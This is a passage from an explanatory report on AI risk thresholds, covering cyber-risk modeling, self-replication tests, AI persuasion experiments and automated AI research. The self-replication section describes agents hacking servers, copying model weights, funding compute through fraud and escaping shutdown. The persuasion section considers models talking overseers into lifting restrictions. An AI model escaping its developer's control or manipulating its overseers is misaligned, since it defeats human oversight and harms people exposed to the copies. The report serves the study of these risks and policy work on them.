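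The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered all the questions in a two-hour online workshop. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to make, discuss and revise an estimate. The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. From the remaining answers, they concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

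Those ranges don't show how sharply the two groups of experts disagreed. For the hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while both remaining experts in the other gave 38%. The average is about 58%, which is about 12 points from the nearest estimate. The first group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them greatly. The second group thought that the puzzles were isolated problems, while real malicious software involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

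If AI left the other steps unchanged, the first group's estimates would imply that attackers were about 2.8 to 3 times as likely to succeed overall, and the second group's that they were about 1.5 times as likely. With a threshold of three, as in the worked example, the model would be at or just below the threshold by the first group's estimates and at half of it by the second group's. More test results of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the experts already had the same information about what the model could do and disagreed about how the puzzles related to crime. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, rather than more puzzles.

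The experts' agreement within each group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they discussed their answers. On the second-hardest puzzle, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after talking with colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimates each time.

### From one step to nine scenarios

SaferAI published two papers in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for building complete risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a first application of the method and covers nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state.

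Each risk model contains the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers break the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every required step does, so they estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, then multiply these chances together. A small increase in the chance of every step can therefore produce a large increase in the overall chance of success.

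The researchers took their starting figures from incident records, published statistics and case studies, and had a specialist review each risk model. They linked the inputs to scores on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each input and level of difficulty, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them, to estimate the likelihood of different yearly losses.

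Such detail takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. To cover more scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers.

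In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70% lower. Once the researchers combined all the inputs, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. In the worked example, a tenfold error in the number of attempts had the same effect on the threshold.

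The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so it was greatest for the most capable AI models, which are the most likely to be near a threshold. This supports the lesson of the worked example, because tests of a model provide little information about how many people will attack or how much damage they will do.

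A few very high estimates strongly influenced the human result. The average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses. A regulator who limited the average loss would therefore set a much stricter capability threshold than one who limited the loss in a typical simulation, even if both used the same data.

In the risk models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. No single input accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, so the work has not yet produced a threshold that a developer could adopt. The calculated risk also stops rising once an AI model can solve every task in the benchmarks.

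### Useful assumptions or false precision

SaferAI defends the method mainly by arguing that people can dispute and improve an explicit number. In the pilot, both groups of experts could have agreed that a very capable model would help criminals "significantly" without anyone noticing that one group meant 38% and the other more than 70%. Researchers can also check a number against what happens. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses barely change, they know they have to revise it.

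The SaferAI team also checked whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and covered attacks without AI, which, unlike attacks using a model that does not yet exist, can be compared with past cases.

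Critics can object that multiplying guesses makes the answer look more precise than any of the guesses are. The problem is worst for rare events, because mistaken estimates take longer to correct from experience. In the worked example, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 90% if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and 73% if AI has tripled that chance to 6%, so one quiet year is almost no evidence either way. Even five quiet years in a row would have a 21% chance at the higher rate, and by then developers would have replaced the AI model several times. Ransomware attacks on small companies are common enough for yearly losses to improve the estimates, but there is no historical rate for a model escaping its developer's control.

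Some test scores are also unsuitable for this kind of calculation. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial AI models on chemical and biological misuse and used another model to grade the results. The grader ranked the AI models in roughly the same order as human experts did, but its scores were about 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. The paper therefore uses the scores only to rank the models, whereas a risk model requires an estimate of how capable an AI model is.

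This objection rules out using the calculations to decide releases automatically, which Koessler and colleagues also reject for now. But anyone who sets a capability threshold to keep harm within a limit without calculating still makes assumptions about the number of attackers and the damage they could do, even if only by instinct. Working backwards from an existing threshold can also reveal the assumptions behind it. Anthropic expected a fivefold uplift in its test of written plans for biological weapons to bring significant extra risk. If better plans led to proportionally more successful attacks, which is doubtful, a fivefold limit would make sense only if the expected loss without AI was about a fifth of what Anthropic would tolerate. An outsider who knew both figures could dispute whether five was the right number.

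The most useful result of the calculation may be a list of what to investigate next. In the worked example, better information about the number of attempts would help set the threshold more than another benchmark would. Companies know the most about what their models can do and how people use them, but governments have the intelligence on attackers and their aims, so a company working alone is probably guessing at one of the most important inputs.

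### Who should set the tolerance

No experiment could show that $300 million a year is the right amount of loss to accept. The amount depends on how people weigh possible deaths and damage against the benefits of AI, how much they are willing to spend on safeguards, and whether they would rather restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have a better claim than companies to make this judgement, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

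Even if a regulator sets the tolerance in advance, a company can still produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. They could also have different people assess each step of an attack, so that no single assessor estimates the whole risk.

Existing limits in other industries vary too much for regulators to simply copy one. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. A limit on expected loss does not reflect this aversion. Under such a limit, a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a one-in-10,000 chance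 of losing $1 trillion, although many people would pay more to avoid the second.

Karnofsky's damage bar loosely combines likelihood and severity, and he uses it to choose which capabilities to watch. Some statutes define how much harm counts as catastrophic, but a risk threshold also needs a limit on the probability of that harm.

The regulator must also decide what the limit covers. If it allowed $300 million for each of SaferAI's nine scenarios, it would be accepting $2.7 billion in total. American regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch, each of about 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Another complication is that several AI companies offer similar models. If each company assumes that its rivals will release a dangerous model anyway, it can claim that its own model adds almost nothing to the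 risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that all of them could then behave recklessly. A company cannot solve this problem by setting its own tolerance, because the total risk depends on what the others do.

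## Self-replication, an early threshold later downgraded

Self-replication is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and run there. It was one of the first dangerous capabilities anyone tested, and both Anthropic and OpenAI included it in their first safety policies. Anthropic downgraded it in October 2024, and OpenAI did so in April 2025. Over the next year, success rates in tests rose steeply.

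### A model that nobody can switch off

In the threat model, an AI model ends up running on a computer that its developer does not control, because it copied its own weights there or because someone stole or published them. To get more processors, the model earns or steals money to rent them, or breaks into machines that have them. It then installs further copies, which do the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety group Palisade Research, points out that people would have to disable every copy, because such a population could not be contained at a single point.

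The harm from self-replication would come from the fraud or break-ins that pay for the computers, or from whatever else the copies do once they are out of the developer's reach, not from the copying itself. Escape also defeats most other safeguards, because a developer can monitor or withdraw a model only while the developer controls the machines it runs on.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave an early version to ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The testers found the model ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Later that year they published 12 tasks related to those abilities, and the four AI agents they tested completed only the easiest. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), other developers' early reports commonly found that models lacked the creativity,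 planning and persistence for some of the tasks involved.

In 2024, METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication and found no decisive barrier to it. AI agents looked able to raise money, since a 5% share of one common type of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought that competent agents could probably buy processors despite identity checks and hide most of them from the authorities. The income is the most doubtful part of the analysis, because the agents would have to compete with human criminals who would be using AI too.

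### How the threshold lost its force

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, the company would pause or delay its models if it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. Early signs of self-replication were enough to put a model at ASL-3, the level Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4 because of biological risk. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A capable model would therefore have counted as lacking the ability if poor elicitation by evaluators kept its score below 50%.

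In the 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, a model reached the boundary if it passed at least half the tasks, and succeeding in one attempt out of ten counted as a pass. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, objects that this figure is hard to translate into risk to society. It was cautious, though, because if replication took five steps and a model managed each one time in ten, it would complete all five in a row once in 100,000 tries.

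The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, but Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparations. The company explained the new policy in general terms, citing a year's lessons and a wish for proportionate rules. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had not explained this particular change. According to Air and colleagues, version 3.0 removed self-replication from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely in 2026.

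OpenAI's first framework tracked self-replication as part of a category called model autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category up. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, so a model that reaches the threshold must have safeguards. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" became a research category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI gave only a brief reason for the change.

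OpenAI tracks a capability only if it has a plausible path to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must also be measurable. The harm must be one that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that the threat model for replication was "not yet sufficiently mature", without saying which of these criteria it failed. The last criterion is an argument for tracking replication, because copies that nobody can shut down would make other harms impossible to remedy.

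OpenAI also defines the research category narrowly. To qualify, a model must survive, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, all without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A model that spreads by hacking therefore belongs mainly under cybersecurity.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the downgrade. He thought the threat was clearly mature enough to track, because autonomy was advancing rapidly and a British benchmark published that week showed models were close to self-replication. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the research categories, which also include the ability to undermine safeguards.

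### The whole task or its parts

By then, researchers in China had announced that AI had crossed the red line on self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of agents built on two models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The agents made a working copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. Pan and colleagues warned that this could lead to an uncontrolled population of AI systems that collude against people. Nine months earlier, the scientists meeting in Beijing had made copying without human approval one of their red lines.

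The trials support a narrower claim, that the agents could copy themselves when researchers told them to and gave them the weights and a suitable machine. The agents did not need to raise money, break into anything or stop anyone from switching off the copy. They installed and started a large piece of software, which is a necessary step in the threat model but also routine work for a system administrator. The 2025 follow-up defends the approach by arguing that earlier evaluations had tested only separate subtasks, while this one tested replication from end to end. That is an advantage, but the test left out most of the obstacles.

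The UK AI Security Institute took the opposite approach in RepliBench, the benchmark Mowshowitz had in mind. It divided the threat into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights off the developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The institute concluded that the models had many of the component skills and were improving quickly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

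If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a step within ten attempts, and the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance on each attempt is about 6.7%, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5. With one attempt at each of four such steps, the agent would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of completing them all. With ten attempts at each step, its chance would be about 6%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can try again after a mistake. It can retype a wrong command in seconds, but it may not get a second attempt if a bank or a security team notices the agent.

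The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later reported a success rate on component tasks of over 60% in 2025, up from under 5% in 2023. Even at 60% a step, a model would complete four steps in a row only 13% of the time, and a single step that it always failed would prevent it from replicating. Component tests are good at finding such a step, but they cannot establish how well a model combines its skills.

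### Copies that break in

Air and colleagues tested more of the sequence together in 2026. Their agents had to break into a server, install a model and the software to run it, and get the copy to answer a request. The researchers told the agents which server to attack but not what was wrong with it. Each server had one common, easily exploited flaw and no additional defences.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
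|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The rise among the Claude models is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. The table omits runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable for a test of capability, but GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. If those counted as failures, its success rate would be about 15%.

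Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so in these runs they installed a Qwen model instead. Qwen models copied themselves, and the most successful did so in 16 of 48 runs, using a single graphics processor. In one demonstration, this model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, but the researchers had set the order of the machines in advance.

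Offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports his view that the results would look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Sending 100 gigabytes across a network after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

A population of copies grows if each copy creates more than one new copy on average before someone shuts it down. That average is *n* × *s*, where *n* is the number of targets a copy attacks and *s* is the probability that each attack succeeds. At Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, two targets are enough. At 6%, it takes 17. The experiments measured *s* against weak defences but did not measure *n*, which depends on how many vulnerable machines with suitable processors a copy can find and how quickly defenders react.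 In Palisade's public simulator, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers consider this figure an upper limit.

Smaller models could raise *n* considerably, because many more machines can run them. In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on cheap household devices, which are often badly secured. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report, describes how the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The researchers installed that model themselves. In a separate test, the open model GLM-5.2 had to spread an AI model to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached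 all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 was spreading a weaker model with 8 billion parameters, so the test does not show that the copies could have continued the process. Anthropic had also removed some security steps. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic expected them to manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

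An agent might also spread without its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post, considers agents defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, two million times smaller than O'Reilly's 100 gigabytes. Such an agent is much easier to copy and hide, but if it relies on a commercial model, the company that runs the model can cut it off. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere avoided that weakness by building a prototype computer virus, described in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*, that runs open models on the machines it infects.

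In all these experiments, people had told the agents to spread. Common Dreams reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude did not copy itself out in any of the real break-ins the company disclosed in 2026.

### Whether the downgrade was right

Anthropic's first threshold was too low. It tied expensive safeguards to tasks that a model might pass one time in ten, long before the model could keep itself running outside its developer's control. OpenAI also had reason to rely on its other categories, because much of the danger in the Palisade experiments came from the ability to break into computers, which OpenAI already tracked. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, a month before it released GPT-5.4. That rating requires tighter security and, for large internal deployments, safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Given those requirements,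 a separate threshold for replication might have added little.

But a company can give a model a cybersecurity rating without working out how it would find and shut down the model's copies. OpenAI plans to make replication a tracked category again if the capability advances, but its framework doesn't specify a test result that would require this. Without a deadline or a threshold, a company can indefinitely put off the work that an immature threat model needs. Both companies should have replaced the old threshold with a better one.

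A developer's threshold would do little about open models such as Qwen and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Device makers, cloud companies and governments are better placed to slow replication by these models. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's researchers now advise people to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay", although the company had dropped its own replication threshold earlier the same year.

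A government institute could make self-replication a useful warning sign again by testing the leading open and closed models on a monitored network, where they would have to find their own targets and keep their copies running while defenders tried to remove them. A model would cross the threshold if its copies multiplied faster than the defenders could remove them. The alert should come earlier, perhaps when a copy first survives long enough to make another, and go to cloud companies and device makers as well as the model's developer.

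## Persuasion, on which developers' lists disagree

When OpenAI downgraded self-replication in April 2025, it also removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which had originally tracked it as one of four categories. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for what it calls harmful manipulation. The best evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people appeared in 2026, after both decisions.

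### What the companies decided

OpenAI gave two main reasons: the risks from persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which cover only severe harm, and it believed that many of those risks needed solutions from society as a whole. It therefore relies on rules about use. It bans political campaigning and lobbying with its products, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards that show where a piece of content came from. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

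The first reason depends on how OpenAI defines harm. Its definition is based on deaths, injuries and economic damage, so it can exclude a manipulated election that kills nobody and has no obvious financial cost, even if the model was very persuasive.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its threshold in September 2025, and the April 2026 version of its framework keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially". It recommends moderately strict protection of the model's weights, and argues against costlier measures because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also looked to society for defences, but treated them as a reason to set no threshold.

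Anthropic has no comparable threshold for harmful manipulation in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers that risk in a separate framework, published in December 2025 to comply with California's AI safety law and other rules. Anthropic says this framework rates models in tiers against the risks it covers, but its summary does not give the tiers.

OpenAI also returned to the subject because of legal duties. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and defines tiers of capability. It does neither for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before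 it.

### Voters, users and overseers

Persuasion could do harm in several ways, and each needs its own test. For example, a political campaign or a foreign government could use a model to hold millions of conversations that it could not afford to pay people to hold. The relevant measures are the average effect on a large audience and the cost of producing it, which is why Karnofsky defined his persuasion tripwire by effect per dollar.

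A model could also manipulate one person over weeks or months, for example a lonely user who comes to rely on its advice about money. To test for this, researchers would need to follow people through repeated conversations and check whether they acted against their own interests. Google DeepMind (2026) has described a study that covers part of this. Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, one uses a model explicitly instructed to steer participants, and one uses a model without explicit instructions to do so. The researchers then measure attitudes again and observe participants' behavior. They assess both how prone the model is to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

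The people who oversee AI systems are another possible target. A model might persuade an employee to lift its restrictions, or an auditor to approve it. Average effects are a poor guide here, because one success may be enough. Suppose a model can talk only one employee in 50 into breaking a rule. If it approaches 50 employees and their decisions are independent, it has about a 64% chance of persuading at least one. If the company requires two named people to agree, the chance of persuading both falls to one in 2,500.

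OpenAI still studies parts of this danger in other research categories. The category on undermining safeguards includes deceiving people and colluding with the AI models that monitor a system. The one on long-range autonomy includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Dropping persuasion therefore left political campaigning and the manipulation of ordinary users least covered.

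### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of skilled persuader. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, in which either an AI model or a person argued for the proposal. Afterward, they rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a model or a person. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

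The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large earlier study led by Hackenburg, had found this strategy the most effective. It also found that conversations with more checkable factual claims tended to be more persuasive.

The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard. Ordinary participants could earn a £10 bonus, and the best persuaders in the other groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

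| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

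Coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

The AI won largely because it wrote longer replies, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

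Accuracy mattered much less. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the claims were false.

These results make a threshold harder to design. People want chatbots to produce relevant facts quickly, so a developer can't remove this source of persuasive power without making the product worse. Limiting a model to slower, shorter replies would help, but an attacker with a stolen or openly available model would not keep that limit. Testing whether a model makes accurate claims when asked to persuade may be more useful than measuring how persuasive it is, because a developer can improve accuracy without losing anything of value.

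### The donation experiment

Changing someone's opinion in a survey is easier than getting them to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio applies only to the increases, not to total donations, because the control group also gave money. The exact ratio is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The evidence that the AI did better is much firmer, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence for its lead over the canvassers.

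Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the political questions, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

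The long-term political effect is small, but any effect ten months after a 14-minute chat is remarkable. The follow-up also leaves out the first few days after the chat, which matter most to a campaign. If a campaign talks to voters in the last week before an election, the effect needs to last only a few days.

### From a conversation to a campaign

To measure effect per dollar, as Karnofsky proposed, researchers would have to compare an AI campaign with existing methods such as television advertising and canvassing. The canvassers in the Oxford experiments are a suitable comparison, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect per conversation. To convert that into cost per person persuaded, a campaign would need to know how many people would agree to talk.

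Let *a* be the cost of approaching one person, *q* the share of those approached who complete a conversation, *m* the cost of holding it, and *e* the chance that it produces the change the campaign wants. Then

cost per person persuaded = (*a*/*q* + *m*)/*e*

As an invented example, suppose that messaging someone to ask for a conversation costs 10 cents, the conversation costs another 10 cents with an AI or $5 with a paid canvasser, and the AI persuades people at twice the canvasser's rate. If everyone who gets a message agrees to talk, the AI is about 51 times as cost-effective. If only one in 100 agrees, finding each willing person costs $10 in either case, and the AI is only about three times as cost-effective.

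The experiments provide evidence about *e* but very little about *q*, because the participants had volunteered and were paid about £12 an hour. Few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that, for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A campaign might reach people by placing its arguments in chatbots they already use, but it would need the chatbot company's cooperation or some other way to influence the answers.

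The effect also depends on what the other side does. Each participant heard only the case for a proposal. If rival campaigns have equally good models and reach the same voters, much of their influence may cancel out, though these experiments did not test this. If only one side has such a model, that side keeps the advantage. Even with equal access, the developer could favour one side by choosing which positions the model will argue for.

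### A threshold or rules on use

The case for OpenAI's approach is that persuasion is too diffuse for a capability threshold. A model needs the same skill to write propaganda as to write a harmless message urging people to vote or support a charity. The harm depends on who is behind the message, whether it is true, and how many fake accounts repeat it. A developer can look for those things once people are using the model, but not in a test before release. The effects of persuasion also fade quickly, which suggests that society would have some time to respond, unlike after the release of a pathogen.

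Usage rules have weaknesses too. A company can monitor only its own service, so it will miss campaigns that run on stolen models or on models with public weights. Karnofsky warned that if developers ban political persuasion, only rule-breakers will have the strongest tools. He thought the best response in some cases might be to let everyone use AI for persuasion, although that could make it easier to turn money into political power. Without a threshold or regular test, a developer also has no agreed point at which to reconsider its rules.

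Mowshowitz was not convinced by OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion from its framework. He thinks OpenAI was considering harms that are "mundane and reversible", and he doubts that the threat will stay that way. He also objects to adding dangers to the framework only once they are known, since an earlier version had a separate category for unknown dangers. The Oxford experiments partly support him, because they found, about a year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, that AI could beat expert persuaders. But they did not find the extreme powers of persuasion that worry him most, and none of them involved an AI system trying to influence its overseers.

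The evidence does not yet justify holding back a model because it is persuasive. AI persuades better than experts in text conversations, but these experiments can't establish whether it would make a real campaign dramatically cheaper. Google's threshold gives the company a reason to keep testing, but outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed it until Google attaches a number to it. OpenAI should now make persuasion a research category, as it did with self-replication, and keep measuring it without setting a threshold. It should begin with a field trial that records how many people agree to talk, what each conversation costs, and how much of the effect remains a week later.

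## Automated AI research and the speed of progress

A model that automates AI research could leave everyone less time to prepare for every other dangerous capability, even though the work itself (writing code, running experiments and helping to build better models) harms nobody and is what its developer wants. Karnofsky made automated AI research one of his tripwires partly because it could shorten that time. Suppose a developer expects a model to reach a dangerous level of biological skill in two years, and needs 18 months to build the safeguards. If progress becomes twice as fast, the model reaches that level in one year, six months before the safeguards are ready.

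*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop with 20 participants, calls this problem adaptation lag. When the paper appeared in 2025, government institutes tested models only before public release, so they could miss rapid gains inside a company. The paper also estimates that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Faster progress would also make theft more serious, because a stolen model that can do AI research could keep improving after the theft.

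AI might also speed up work on safeguards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself drove. But some defences depend on legislatures, suppliers and hospitals, and faster research in a laboratory does little to speed those up.

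### How the feedback could work

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company said it had not reached that point. Progress could accelerate well before then, through a feedback loop described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model does more of the research, which produces still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the developer hired nobody and bought no more chips.

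Automating all the research would not guarantee it, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort just to keep improving at a steady rate. The loop has to be strong enough to overcome this, and in the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. The second term, *e*, is the proportional increase in research effort when a model's capability rises by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The third, *c*, is the number of points capability rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

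Past models suggest that *c* is about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point appears to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineering at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per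 point to be rising.

Their conclusion depends heavily on *r*. They based it on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. If the other numbers stay the same, the higher estimate raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% figure already exceeds. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which numbers to measure than for ruling out self-sustaining acceleration.

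A weaker loop can still make progress much faster without accelerating it indefinitely. At 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, each improvement would eventually lead to another about 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. Including the original improvement, the total would be about 2.5 times its size.

### Where it may stall

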